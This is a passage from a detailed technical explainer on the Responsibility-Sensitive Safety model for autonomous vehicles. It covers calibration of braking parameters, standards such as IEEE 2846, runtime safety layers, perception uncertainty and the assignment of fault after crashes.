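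The following distances come from their worked example, in which both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds and the ego vehicle may accelerate at 2.9 m/s² while reacting. Braking rates are in g, where 1 g is 9.8 m/s².

| Front car's hardest braking | Ego vehicle brakes at 0.05–0.1 g | 0.1–0.3 g | 0.4–0.5 g | 0.6–1.0 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 g | 621.0 m | 263.8 m | 5.2 m | 2.2 m |
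| 0.5–0.6 g | 674.1 m | 316.9 m | 49.1 m | 19.3 m |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 m | 338.2 m | 70.3 m | 40.5 m |
| Over 1 g, with no upper limit | 727.2 m | 370.0 m | 102.2 m | 72.4 m |

A car that used one distance for all these conditions would have to stay 727 metres back. With separate domains, it can drive 40.5 metres behind an ordinary car on a good road. The distances differ by hundreds of metres between columns, whereas perfect knowledge of the front car's brakes shortens the distance by at most 106 metres in any column. Knowing its own grip is therefore more useful to the ego vehicle, and this is also easier to find out. Koopman and colleagues suggest that it could test its brakes lightly from time to time, though they say the drawbacks of such tests need more study.

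Narrower domains allow shorter distances, but each needs its own engineering and testing. Koopman and colleagues would split a domain only if doing so substantially shortened the distance in common situations and the car could tell which part it was in. They would leave rare conditions in large, cautious domains. A new vehicle could start out limited to under 20 km/h in many of them, and drive faster as its developers finished the detailed work.

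The choice of domain can also draw on knowledge that doesn't fit into a braking formula. The car can use a map and a thermometer to infer that the bridge ahead may be icy. A ball rolling into the street makes it much more likely that a child will follow, so the car can switch to a domain that requires very low speed. Late at night, with no children about, it can pass parked cars faster. It can also take messages from other vehicles into account without treating them as certain.

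#### What remains uncertain

RSS can provide a proof within each domain, but it remains uncertain whether the car has selected a domain that contains the real conditions. If it selects "dry road" on a frozen bridge, the proof for dry roads is still correct but doesn't apply. A company that presents a proof for every domain therefore also needs evidence of how often the car selects the wrong domain, and how much too short the gap is when it does.

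Evidence that the car chooses suitable parameter values has to be statistical, but it should be easier to collect than a record of crashes. Engineers can measure the friction on a stretch of road and compare it with the value the car chose, whether or not anything went wrong. Evidence for rare conditions is still hard to collect, because a fleet may drive for years before it encounters some combinations of slope, surface and worn tyres.

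Switching between domains is harder than defining them. The proof for following another car requires the gap to shrink gradually to the safe distance, but a change of domain makes the safe distance jump. In the table, a car that leaves a good road for ice, where it can count on braking at only 0.1 g, needs 338 metres instead of 40.5 if the front car may still brake at 1 g. If it drove 5 m/s slower than the front car, it would take about a minute to open up the extra 298 metres. The ego vehicle therefore has to start widening the gap well before it reaches the ice, or slow down so much that it no longer needs such a gap. Koopman and colleagues propose switching early, but they left a mathematical framework for managing the transitions to future work.

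### Fitting the values to recorded driving

RSS is supposed to reflect what people consider reasonable, which makes recordings of ordinary driving a plausible source of parameter values. Several groups have used naturalistic driving studies, which record people driving their own way in everyday traffic. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and evaluation of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model of autonomous car-following maneuvers*, used such data to calibrate RSS for one car following another. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) calibrated RSS on 200 cut-ins from Shanghai in which the time to collision fell below 3 seconds, and replayed each event's conditions in a simulator.

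More recordings do not remove one difficulty with this approach. The parameter b_max is meant to cover how hard drivers might brake, but recordings show only how hard they did. Most drivers never make an emergency stop while being recorded, so a value fitted to everyday braking will be too low. The 36-metre gap at the start of this section came from such a value.

*RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (Huang, Elli and colleagues, 2021) presents a method designed to work without a large set of crashes, since crash data are scarce. It treats the choice of parameters as an optimisation problem and checks the results against both safe and safety-critical driving. The paper evaluates the calibrated model on data from Los Angeles. This does not establish whether the values would suit another city, or whether Los Angeles drivers keep distances that a machine ought to copy.

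In the largest of the Shanghai studies, *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested the RSS formula on 6,146 episodes of car-following on motorways, of which 223 were near-crashes. They considered the original RSS distance too conservative, so they changed the formula to use the car's acceleration a moment earlier, when that was positive, instead of the highest acceleration it might choose. They also added a small gap for cars at a standstill.

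They built both versions into two standard kinds of controller, one that follows a formula for how drivers keep their distance and one that repeatedly plans a short way ahead. The modified distance led to higher average speeds, smaller gaps and more comfortable acceleration. RSS reduced the severity of at least 80 percent of the near-crashes. For most of these, the planning controller with the modified distance raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 seconds to 4.08, and the other controller raised it from 1.53 to 3.44.

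These results suggest that shorter gaps than the original formula requires can still be much safer than human driving. They are weaker evidence about the modified formula itself, because the change made the cars' acceleration unstable in places. Hassanin and colleagues therefore altered the controllers too, and some of the improvement may come from those alterations. Time to collision is also a poor measure of safety when a car follows closely at the same speed as the car ahead. The proof for the shorter distance holds only under Crisafulli and colleagues' condition that the car doesn't accelerate harder before its next check, and acceleration measured a moment ago doesn't guarantee that.

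More recent work lets the values change as the car drives. *SafeCast* (2025) describes a system that predicts how nearby road users will move. It assumes a response time of 0.8 seconds on motorways and estimates limits on acceleration, braking and sideways movement from nearby vehicles' recent paths. These estimates let it account for differences in weather, vehicles and driving styles. Li, Wu and colleagues argue in *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving* that fixed settings can make a car unsafe in some scenarios and inefficient in others.

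Adaptation of this kind makes sense for predicting what a driver will probably do, but it is riskier for setting a safety limit. A driver who has braked gently for the last ten minutes can still brake hard when a deer runs out, and little can be inferred from the gentle braking about how the car would then brake. Adaptive estimates are safer for the ego vehicle's own grip, which it can test, than for the intentions and brakes of the driver ahead.

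### The effect on traffic

Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) note that RSS reduces traffic efficiency by requiring long following distances. They looked for a way to improve efficiency in adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead. The effect of RSS on traffic depends on speed as well as the parameter values. With the example values, a lane can carry about 1,440 cars an hour at 30 m/s. At 15 m/s, the safe distance falls to 21 metres and the lane can carry about 2,080. Stopping distances grow with the square of speed, so a crowded motorway could carry more RSS-compliant cars if they all drove more slowly.

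That calculation assumes smooth traffic in a single lane. Real traffic also includes merging, uneven speeds and drivers who move into any gap they find, so modelling it requires simulation. Koopman and colleagues cite a 2019 motorway simulation by Mattas, Makridis and colleagues that compared RSS with human drivers under various parameter values. Changing the braking assumptions alone can move a lane's capacity from 820 to 2,100 cars an hour, so a finding for one set of values can't establish whether RSS in general slows traffic.

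Mobileye's *Vision Zero* paper claims in its full title to eliminate road accidents "without compromising traffic throughput", but it does not test this claim with traffic data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reason that their driver-assistance system would intervene only when a driver got too close, whereas measures such as lower speed limits slow everyone down. They calculate that reducing speed from 50 to 30 km/h adds 66 percent to travel time. But widening a gap also takes up road space, and gentler braking requires longer gaps.

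The proposed system increases its braking gradually, so it needs another parameter, the rate of increase. Suppose that rate is 2 m/s² per second, up to a maximum of 4 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s and the front car can brake at 8 m/s², the system must begin to brake at a distance of 86 metres. A car that braked at the full 4 m/s² immediately would need 56 metres. Neither figure includes a response time. Drivers would have to accept about 30 metres of extra distance in return for smoother braking.

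The paper's estimate that the system would eliminate about 99 percent of crashes is also based on an assumption, not fitted data. It assumes that the system fails in one dangerous situation out of a hundred. The paper contrasts this estimate with a study of real cars by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, which found that those with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had 64 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries.

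### Who sets the values

No formula can determine the right balance, so somebody has to decide it. Mobileye compares the parameters to speed limits, which authorities set according to local conditions. One country might require longer gaps for safety, and another might prefer cars that fit in more easily with its traffic. If a country sets no requirement, the developer chooses the values.

One good reason to leave some values to developers is that fixing them in a requirement could hinder innovation, as Ciuffo, Mattas and Galassi (2020) warn in *Safety assurance of automated driving systems*, a presentation by the European Commission's research centre. A car whose better sensors give it a shorter response time should be able to use that value. For their own simulations of cut-ins, they used braking of 6 m/s² and a response time of 1 second, which came from discussions in a United Nations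 working group. If both cars brake at that rate and the ego vehicle may accelerate at 3 m/s² while reacting, the safe distance at 30 m/s is 47 metres. This is shorter than 69.9 metres, despite the much slower response, because the calculation assumes that neither car can brake harder than the other. People who know only the response time a company advertises therefore know little about how closely its cars will follow.

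Manufacturers can't independently choose what their cars assume about other cars without weakening the no-collision theorem. Suppose one manufacturer sets b_max at 10 m/s² and another sets it at 8 m/s². A car from the first may brake at 10 m/s² in front of a car from the second, which has left room for only 8. Both cars follow the rules under their own manufacturer's values, but they can still collide. The theorem requires the car behind to assume at least as much braking as the car in front is allowed to use. It seems sensible for manufacturers to declare and demonstrate their own cars' response times and braking performance, and for a public body to set the limits that all cars assume of one another.

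#### What IEEE 2846 requires

The best-known attempt at a common standard is IEEE 2846, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional body that also writes technical standards. Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* reported that the project initially planned a mathematical model that started from RSS and allowed regional adjustments. Weast, then at Intel, led the working group.

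The standard that appeared in 2022 is more modest. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes the standard's binding content as a minimum set of assumptions about how other road users may reasonably be expected to behave, for an initial set of driving scenarios. The assumptions concern properties of motion, such as how hard the car in front may brake, and cover pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles. A developer has to take them into account in its safety model. RSS is one model that can do so, but the standard doesn't prescribe it or any other formula.

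IEEE 2846 identifies the assumptions but does not set universal values for them. When the standard came out, IEEE (2022) also published a review of the literature on how road users move, which developers can consult when choosing values. According to IEEE (2024), a separate document, IEEE 3321, offers approaches for finding reasonably foreseeable values in a given context, updating them as a situation develops, and checking them against the output of the safety model. It is a recommended practice, so it gives guidance rather than requirements.

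IEEE 2846 remains in force. A 2025 amendment, listed as 2846a, adds lane-change scenarios and more types of road user. According to its project description, the amendment prescribes no specific behaviour on the road, and compliance does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. A company that complies with IEEE 2846 has considered a required list of assumptions, but anyone assessing its cars still needs to ask which values it chose, for which roads, and on what evidence.

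#### National standards

China came closest to announcing a national standard built on RSS. Intel (2019) reported in January that China ITS, which it called the standards body for the country's car market, had approved a proposal to base a forthcoming standard on RSS. According to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Intel's Framework for Automated Vehicle Safety Standard Gaining Global Acceptance* (2019), a working group was to define safety thresholds, dangerous situations and proper responses. That would have meant choosing parameter values for Chinese roads.

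An approved proposal does not bind a manufacturer. China's first mandatory standard for cars that drive themselves under some or most conditions came in 2026 and takes effect in July 2027. Xiao and Ge (2026), in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*, trace it to a voluntary standard from 2024. The 2019 announcement is not evidence that the mandatory standard uses RSS, let alone sets a value for b_max.

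The Institute of Automated Mobility's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* project in Arizona set out to find representative values from existing American driving data. The project draws on RSS but covers a broader set of safety measures. Regulators could use representative values as a common starting point, but they would still have to decide how far beyond representative driving the cars should be prepared to go.

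## Enforcing the rules in a running car

Well-chosen parameter values don't help if the car can exceed the limits they produce. The driving policy may be a large neural network, and nobody knows how to prove that it will brake every time RSS requires it. Engineers therefore place a safety layer between the policy and the car's controls. A monitor in this layer checks the RSS conditions many times a second and lets the policy drive while the conditions hold. When a condition is about to fail, the monitor switches to a much simpler controller, which carries out the proper response. The monitor returns control to the policy once the conditions hold again.

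Control engineers call this a simplex architecture. Hasuo points out that RSS supplies both parts it needs, since each rule pairs a condition for the monitor with a response for the simple controller. The driving policy can then pursue comfort, speed and fuel economy by any method. Nobody has to verify the policy, because the safety proof concerns only the monitor, the simple controller and the way the car moves. But the proof covers only the scenarios for which the layer has a rule, and in all others the policy drives unsupervised.

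### Proving that the handovers are safe

Switching to the proper response and back again needs its own proof, in addition to the proof that the response works. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* describes its proof as the first for a safety architecture built on RSS. One difficulty was that a car might switch back and forth forever. It could brake until the gap was just safe, return control to a policy that sped up, and immediately have to brake again. This need not cause a crash, but the car might never finish a manoeuvre such as pulling over.

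The paper proves that either of two remedies stops this. The first leaves the simple controller in charge after a fixed number of handovers. The second makes the simple controller keep control for a minimum time at each turn, and permanently after an overall deadline. The layer also takes over when the gap comes within a small margin of the safe distance, and hands back control only when the gap exceeds that distance by a larger margin.

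The researchers simulated a car (the ego vehicle) that had to pull onto the shoulder of a three-lane road, using a research planner from Mazda as the driving policy. Two simpler controllers backed it up. The first could reach the stopping place as long as the other cars kept a constant speed, and the second only avoided collisions. In one run, another car braked while the ego vehicle was accelerating to merge. The second controller braked, then gave control back when the danger had passed, and the ego vehicle completed the merge. When the other car braked for longer, the ego vehicle merged further back instead. There were no collisions in any run. The proof assumes that nobody drives into the ego vehicle from behind, so it does not cover following drivers who are surprised by its braking.

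Switching also takes time. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa, 2024) models a car in which the policy keeps control during the cycle when the monitor decides to switch. The monitor must therefore look two cycles ahead and assume full acceleration throughout.

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a point where it must stop. The simple controller brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 50 metres to stop the car. If a cycle takes 0.1 seconds and the policy can accelerate at 2 m/s², the monitor has to switch to the simple controller when the car is still 56 metres away. Waiting until 50 metres would be too late, even though the monitor's rule and controller were both correct.

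### One control cycle in the open-source library

Intel's C++ library, which Gaßmann, Oboril and colleagues presented in 2019, shows what a safety layer calculates in each cycle. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s in the middle lane of a motorway and has begun to move left at 0.5 m/s. Its driving policy now commands it to accelerate at 1 m/s² and continue the lane change. The parameter values are those of the earlier examples.

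The cycle begins with a list of nearby road users and their positions and speeds. The library does not produce this list, so whoever builds it into a car must write software to convert the output of the cameras and other sensors, although Intel's *C++ library for integrating Responsibility Sensitive Safety (RSS) with automated driving maps* describes a companion library that does part of this work using a digital map. For each encounter, the surrounding software must also determine whether the two vehicles share a road or meet at a junction, who has priority, and whether the place has lanes.

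The library then pairs the ego vehicle with each road user and checks each pair separately. In this example, we assume the response time has already run out.

| Road user | Result of the check | Limit on the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Van ahead at 30 m/s, 68 m away | Lengthwise distance became unsafe last (69.9 m needed) | Brake at 4 m/s² or harder |
| Car alongside in the left lane, 45 cm away | Sideways distance became unsafe last (47 cm needed) | Slow the leftward drift at 0.8 m/s² or harder |
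| Car alongside in the right lane, 2 m away | Sideways distance is safe | None |
| Car behind at 30 m/s, 50 m away | Lengthwise distance is unsafe | None; the car behind must brake |

The library then combines the results by taking the most severe limit lengthwise, to the left and to the right. Here the ego vehicle must brake at 4 m/s² or harder and stop drifting left, but it may still move right. The library returns these limits as a range of permitted accelerations.

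Finally, software between the policy and the car's controls applies the limits. It replaces the command to accelerate with one to brake at 4 m/s², and steers to end the leftward drift. If the policy had already commanded braking at 5 m/s², that command would pass unchanged. Intel's *RSS System Architecture Overview* leaves this step to the user as well, because it depends on how a particular car represents its commands. The software also has to convert the limits from lane coordinates back to the real road, because a car following a bend needs substantial sideways acceleration on the road but has none in lane coordinates.

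Intel's *Overview* explains that the library calculates the limits from the present state alone, not from the policy's command, and assumes that the ego vehicle will do the worst thing allowed during its response time. Any permitted command is therefore safe during that time. This makes the check simple and independent of the software that produces the commands.

A company that uses the library still has to show that its own first and last steps are correct. In the CARLA driving simulator, for example, the last step can fall short. According to CARLA's *RSS*, the simulator's restrictor works through the throttle, brake and steering, and the simulated car may not reach the acceleration the library requires. The restrictor limits sideways movement simply by steering back towards the direction of the lane.

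### What the layer leaves to the driving policy

Intel intended the library for research, and it implements only the first three of the five principles. Its documentation lists the other two, being cautious where visibility is limited and avoiding crashes that others cause, as not yet implemented. The library has no information about which parts of the road are free to drive on, so it can't check whether a swerve would send the car into a wall. It can only restrict movement in the dangerous direction.

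When a driver who could have stopped runs a red light at a junction, RSS puts the first duty to brake on that driver. Intel notes that the library therefore does not make the car with priority brake. That car's own duty to avoid the crash falls under the fifth principle, which the library lacks. The driving policy can still brake, and the passengers depend on it to do so.

The same is true in any scenario the layer does not recognise, such as a junction whose layout nobody has programmed. Applying the wrong rule may be worse than applying none, because the layer can override a policy that was handling the situation well. Misjudging who has priority would be enough to cause this.

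Even a correct override can be unpleasant. Hasuo warns that proper responses may be quite harsh, since their only purpose is to avoid a collision. In the 2017 paper, the limits are meant for extreme cases, and a comfortable driving policy is expected to stay well away from them. This is the best way to prevent frequent braking, but it requires a policy that takes the limits into account. A network that has learned to follow at the distances people keep will often be too close for RSS, and the layer will brake repeatedly where a human driver would not.

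Drivers behind may see no reason for such braking. Weast argues that needless braking is uncomfortable but will not cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Weast also remarks that human drivers often follow too closely. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s² from 30 m/s, and a driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. If the ego vehicle brakes for only a second, the gap is still about 26 metres when that driver reacts. If it brakes to a stop, the driver behind hits it. A layer that often brakes without a visible reason will lead to more of these crashes.

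### How often the layer intervenes

There are few published measurements of how often a safety layer overrides a driving policy. *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) reports that an RSS monitor, run on selected traffic scenarios, was fast enough even in heavy traffic. Violations were "not frequent" for the chosen vehicle parameters and response times. Other values could give a very different count, because a small change in assumed braking can change the safe distance by tens of metres.

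Hassanin and colleagues provide better evidence that RSS reduces danger, using simulations of near-crashes in Shanghai. But because they built the rule into the car-following controller, their results do not show how often a separate layer would have to overrule a policy not designed around RSS.

#### Driving software outside the car

The most recent road figures come from an unusual use of RSS. Some developers want to save computing power and energy on board by moving part of the driving software to a computer outside the car, connected by a mobile network. The data then take longer to arrive, and the delay varies. In June 2026, researchers at Ulm University adapted RSS to account for these delays in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*. Their car could plan its path on board or have a nearby server do it.

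They measured the response times by placing a dummy object in front of a simulated car. Across 500 runs, 99 percent of reactions took no more than 0.319 seconds with the planner on board and 0.450 seconds with the planner on the server. With the parameter values used in this section and both cars at 30 m/s, these times give safe distances of 70.8 and 76.8 metres.

When the gap first falls below 76.8 metres, the car can keep using the server because it still has time to switch to its own planner. Switching takes 0.054 seconds on average if the car has prepared for it, compared with 0.096 seconds if it has not. Adding the prepared switching time to the on-board response time gives a safe distance of 73.2 metres. Between 73.2 and 76.8 metres, the researchers call the situation "guarded". The server continues to plan, while the car starts its own planner at a reduced rate and sets it up for the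 proper response. Below 73.2 metres, the on-board planner takes over and carries out that response.

The researchers tested this on eight drives in real traffic in Ulm, where a second vehicle deliberately provoked dangerous situations. Seven times the situation became guarded and then safe again, so the car did not have to switch planners. Six times it went from guarded to dangerous, and four times it became dangerous without a guarded stage. The car therefore switched to its own planner and made the proper response ten times.

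The researchers provoked danger far more often than one would expect in ordinary driving, and they added 0.3 seconds to the response times to make dangerous situations easier to create. In their simulations, the new method reduced the time the car spent using the server in dangerous situations, compared with two earlier methods from the same group. RSS defined both the method and the measure of danger, so the comparison shows that the method works as designed but not whether it prevents crashes.

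The choice of response times also weakens the guarantee. RSS needs an upper limit, but neither the 99 percent figure nor the average switching time of 0.054 seconds is one. The car makes about ten decisions a second, so on average one response every ten seconds takes longer than the 99 percent figure. The researchers reply that the next decision follows 0.1 seconds later and will very probably be in time. That is reasonable for ordinary driving, but at 30 m/s each additional 0.1 seconds requires another 4.6 metres, which the proof assumes the car has.

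### When the car misjudges its surroundings

All these checks depend on what the car perceives. If its cameras miss a stationary lorry, the monitor will approve a command to accelerate into it. The 2017 paper distinguishes such misses from "ghosts", where the car reports an object that isn't there, and from errors in measurement or meaning, such as a wrong distance or traffic light colour.

According to the paper, it is unrealistic to expect reasonably priced sensors to locate a car 150 metres away to within 10 centimetres, but an error of 10 percent is achievable. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s overestimates its distance from the vehicle in front by 10 percent. It measures the required 69.9 metres when the actual gap is 63.5. In the worst case that the rule allows, it hits the other vehicle at about 26 km/h if it brakes no harder than b_min. The paper argues that ordinary measurement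 errors are less dangerous than this because a car that drives comfortably usually keeps well over the minimum distance. This is true on an open road, but less so in dense traffic, where the car has to drive close to the minimum to keep its place.

A much smaller error can matter more if it puts an object in the wrong lane. In the paper's example, a car at 30 m/s approaches a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If that vehicle is in the car's lane, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² at once. If it is 5 metres to the side, on the edge of the road, the car can drive on. The two positions differ by about 3 percent of the distance, so a test that measured accuracy as a percentage of distance would pass a system that confused them. The paper therefore measures sideways errors relative to the lane.

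Some perception errors do not affect safety. Weast gives the example of a system that misses an object 50 metres off the side of the road, where RSS would have required no different action. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) describes a test for identifying errors that could affect safety. Engineers calculate which actions RSS would permit given what the car perceived, and which it would permit given a more accurate reference. The error is potentially dangerous if the first set contains an action missing from the second. A system that estimates a pedestrian to be a metre closer than they are passes this test, though it may brake needlessly.

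#### Sensors that fail independently

The 2017 paper sets a target of no more than one safety-critical sensing mistake in a billion hours. Testing a complete system for that long is unrealistic, so the paper proposes building three sensing systems from different technologies. The car treats a situation as dangerous if at least two of them report danger, so a single system can miss a real danger or report a false one without causing harm.

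Let p be the probability that one system makes a given kind of mistake in an hour. If the systems fail independently, the probability that two particular systems both make it is p². There are three possible pairs and two kinds of mistake, so the probability that any two systems make the same kind of mistake is at most 6p². If p is 1 in 100,000, this comes to 6 in 10 billion, which meets the target. Engineers could then run on the order of 100,000 hours of tests on each system, instead of a billion hours on the whole.

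Real failures are never perfectly independent, so the paper includes a factor c for how much more likely two systems are to fail together than by chance. The limit becomes 6cp². Even if only one in every thousand failures of a system coincides with a failure of another, c is 100 and the limit rises to 60 times the target.

Testing the systems separately cannot reveal c. To measure it directly, engineers would have to observe joint failures, which are too rare to observe. The case for a low c therefore has to rest on how the sensors work. Radar copes with bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but the paper argues that a camera would tend to miss objects in fog while lidar would report objects that aren't there. This argument is plausible for the sensors but less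 convincing for the software that processes their data, since two neural networks may both fail to recognise an object missing from both their training sets.

Weast describes a simpler design with two channels, one using only cameras and the other using radar and lidar. Each must be able to support safe driving alone. If each fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million hours. Weast calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but by the paper's own estimate that people cause an injury crash about once in 50,000 hours, it is 2,000 times safer.

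Two channels also provide less protection against ghosts than three. If the car responds whenever either channel reports danger, it misses a real danger only when both channels miss it, but a ghost in either one is enough to make it brake. If each channel produced a ghost once in 10,000 hours, the car would brake for nothing about once in 5,000 hours. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, that would happen about twice a day.

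#### Wider margins when perception is uncertain

The car can allow for perception errors instead of trying to eliminate them. *PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the car use its own uncertainty to adjust the rules. Perception software would report a range for each quantity, wide enough to contain the true value with a chosen level of confidence. The car could then take only actions that RSS would permit for every value in those ranges.

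In their example, the car measures the speed of the vehicle ahead as 30 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, which gives a 95 percent confidence range of 28 to 32 m/s. The lowest speed is the most dangerous because a slower vehicle stops in a shorter distance. With the parameter values used here and the ego vehicle at 30 m/s, assuming 28 m/s for the vehicle ahead instead of 30 m/s increases the safe distance from 69.9 to 77.1 metres.

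This lets the developer increase safety by making the car keep a longer distance, but 95 percent is far below the reliability needed for one mistake in a billion hours. If the errors followed a bell curve exactly, reducing the chance of a mistake to one in a billion at each measurement would require a margin of six standard deviations. The car would have to assume a speed of 24 m/s and stay 90 metres back. Real errors seldom follow a bell curve so far from the average, and large ones tend to be more common than it predicts. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that more caution may slow the car's progress, and they left the question of how to balance caution and progress to later work.

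The method also needs software that estimates its own confidence accurately. When a neural network reports 95 percent confidence, it should be right 95 percent of the time, and developers have to check this on the roads where the car will drive. Using wider ranges for detected objects does not protect the car from an object it has missed.

Later work allows for error more systematically. *Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (2021) starts with a controller designed for perfect perception and adds a stated amount of error to the model. Developers can then work out how much error the controller can tolerate before its guarantee fails. In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (2022), Bernhard, Hart and colleagues let the developer limit the probability that a distance is too short. Their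 method then chooses a distance that keeps the probability below that limit. They tested it on simulated motorway merges.

Salay et al. and Bernhard et al. both take the RSS distance as given and adjust it for error. *CRA* (2026) notes that such methods usually assume a predefined safety requirement, such as a minimum distance, and instead estimates a level of risk from an object's properties and movement and the robot's planned route. This may suit objects that a distance rule handles badly, but it gives up the clear boundary that makes RSS provable.

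### Nvidia's alternative and Mobileye's current position

The chip maker Nvidia released a similar scheme, the Safety Force Field, in 2019. It gives every road user a safety procedure, such as braking to a stop, and calculates the stretch of road each would occupy at each moment while carrying it out. If two road users would be in the same place at the same time, each must do at least as much to reduce the conflict as its safety procedure would. The scheme treats lengthwise and sideways movement together, so it doesn't need a record of which distance became unsafe last. Like RSS, it depends on accurate perception and on assumptions about how other people will brake. Mobileye published an editorial called "Innovation Requires Originality" that accused Nvidia of copying RSS, and still lists it on its RSS page.

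That page describes RSS as part of how the company's autonomous vehicles drive. In August 2026 it still called IEEE 2846 "forthcoming", four years after the standard appeared, so it is a weak source for what Mobileye's latest software does. An older Mobileye fact sheet says that test cars in Jerusalem had shown that RSS was effective in real traffic, and that the Chinese company Baidu had added the open-source library to its Apollo driving platform.

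Mobileye plans to bring robotaxis to the United States in 2027. To judge how well RSS works in them, a regulator would need to know how many hours they had driven, how often the safety layer overrode the driving policy, and how often someone behind then had to brake hard.

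## Judging compliance and fault after a drive or a crash

After a drive or a crash, an investigator can check a recording against the same RSS rules that a safety layer applies during driving, to find out who broke them. The recording has to show both road users' positions and speeds from before the danger began, and the investigator has to know which parameter values to use.

The procedure has four steps:

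1. Find the danger threshold time, the first moment at which the lengthwise and sideways distances were both unsafe.
2. Check which of the two distances was still safe just before that moment. This determines the proper response for each party.
3. Compare each party's proper response with what that party actually did.
4. Hold responsible anyone who did not make the proper response, which may mean both parties.

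The first three steps also work for a near miss.

### A cut-in, judged twice

Mobileye's paper on the US road-safety agency's pre-crash scenarios includes a case where one car changes lanes in front of another. Mobileye judges this case from drawings. The numbers here are illustrative and use the parameter values from the earlier examples.

A merging car at 15 m/s moves sideways at 1 m/s into the path of a following car at 20 m/s. The cars start 1.7 metres apart sideways. The merging car completes its lane change, neither driver brakes, and the following car hits it from behind. At these speeds the safe distance is 45.1 metres lengthwise and 1.12 metres sideways. Two recordings of such a crash differ only in the lengthwise gap at the start.

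| | Starting gap of 30 m | Starting gap of 55 m |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways distance becomes unsafe | 0.58 s | 0.58 s |
| Lengthwise distance becomes unsafe | Unsafe from the start | 1.99 s |
| Danger threshold time | 0.58 s | 1.99 s |
| Proper response | Merging car slows its drift from 0.88 s | Following car brakes at 4 m/s² or harder from 2.29 s |
| What happened | Merging car kept moving over | Following car kept its speed |
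| Responsible party | Merging car | Following car |

The verdict on the first recording seems too lenient on the following driver. The crash comes more than five seconds after the danger begins. The following driver could have prevented it by braking at 0.8 m/s², even after waiting a full second from when the merging car entered their path. The four steps don't detect this failure, because the following car was driving straight and had already satisfied the sideways rule. Mobileye expects the following driver to make a "minimal evasive effort" but blames only the merging driver. An investigator also has to check the fifth principle by asking whether either driver could have avoided the crash without endangering anyone else.

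Changing a parameter value can change which driver is responsible. Suppose the starting gap is 40 metres. If b_min is 4 m/s², that gap is already unsafe when the cars get too close sideways, so the merging driver is responsible. Raising b_min to 5 m/s² reduces the safe distance to 34.5 metres, which makes the following driver responsible. A manufacturer can declare the value its cars use, but no human driver has declared one, so somebody has to choose a value for the human before assigning blame.

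### What the 37 crash types can show

Mobileye took its scenarios from a 2007 study by the US road-safety agency. That study sorted the crashes in a 2004 database into 37 types, which account for about 99.4 percent of crashes involving light vehicles. Mobileye left out types that don't involve a second road user, such as vehicle failures, loss of control and collisions with stationary objects. It postponed scenarios in places without lanes to a later article.

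The paper goes through 14 types by name: four with one vehicle behind another, three with cut-ins or drifting, two with oncoming traffic, four at junctions, and one in which a vehicle hits a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. It treats the first four as a single case. The 99.4 percent therefore describes the agency's whole list, not the share of crashes that RSS has been shown to judge correctly.

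Mobileye wanted to show that people would reach the same verdicts as RSS. But the paper reports no survey, court judgment or reconstruction of a real crash, so the human verdicts are its authors' own. The paper usefully shows that the procedure gives an answer in ordinary two-party crashes, but it doesn't show whether the public would accept those answers.

One junction case also shows how hard it is to apply the definitions consistently. A car turns left across the path of an oncoming car. If the oncoming car still had room to stop when the other began to cross, the oncoming driver is responsible. Otherwise, the turning driver is responsible, because the sideways distance was safe until the turn and that driver did not stop moving sideways. Yet the same paper treats the sideways distance at junctions as almost always unsafe. The ordinary junction rule also makes the turning driver responsible,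 because the turning car should have stopped before crossing, but software that judges recordings needs a single definition.

### Scoring near misses

Crashes are rare, so engineers also want to grade drives without crashes. They can measure danger by counting the moments when a car was closer than the safe distance, or compliance by counting the moments when it failed to make the proper response.

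Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020), in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*, used the first kind of count. They simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, with a simple collision-avoidance system that could detect objects up to 10 metres away. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error to collect rewards, controlled the pedestrian's speed. It received a reward whenever the pedestrian was closer to the car than the RSS safe distance, so it learned to make the pedestrian cross at the worst moments.

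The collision-avoidance system failed in 2,723 of 10,000 runs. A run counted as a failure if the distance was unsafe for at least a quarter of the time steps. In a typical failure, the pedestrian walked at about 2 m/s and was in front of the car when it arrived. A pedestrian moving at about 4 m/s had already crossed by then.

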